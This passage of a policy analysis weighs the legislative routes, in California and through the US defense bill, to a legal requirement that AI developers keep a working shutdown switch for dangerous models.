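The number of people who could block a route is only a rough guide to its chances. An export order needs the fewest people to agree, but they all work for a president who thinks AI needs few guardrails. A single committee chair can stop a bill, just as Paul did, but doesn't have to object in public. But a chair can also change his mind in private, or lose the chairmanship when his party loses the majority, as the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee will in January.

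California looks like the most promising place to get a strong shutdown requirement soon. Its legislature has already passed one, and a new governor will decide whether to sign the next. A national requirement probably has a better chance as part of the defense bill than as a separate bill, because leaders will find floor time for the defense bill anyway and one senator can't stop it. Supporters of the requirement would need to start early in 2027, before the armed services committees write their versions of the bill, and they would need Cruz, or whoever then chairs the Commerce Committee, to allow the attempt.

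If a dangerous model appears before either of those happens, the government would probably send the developer another letter like the one in June and would have to hope the company had kept a working switch.
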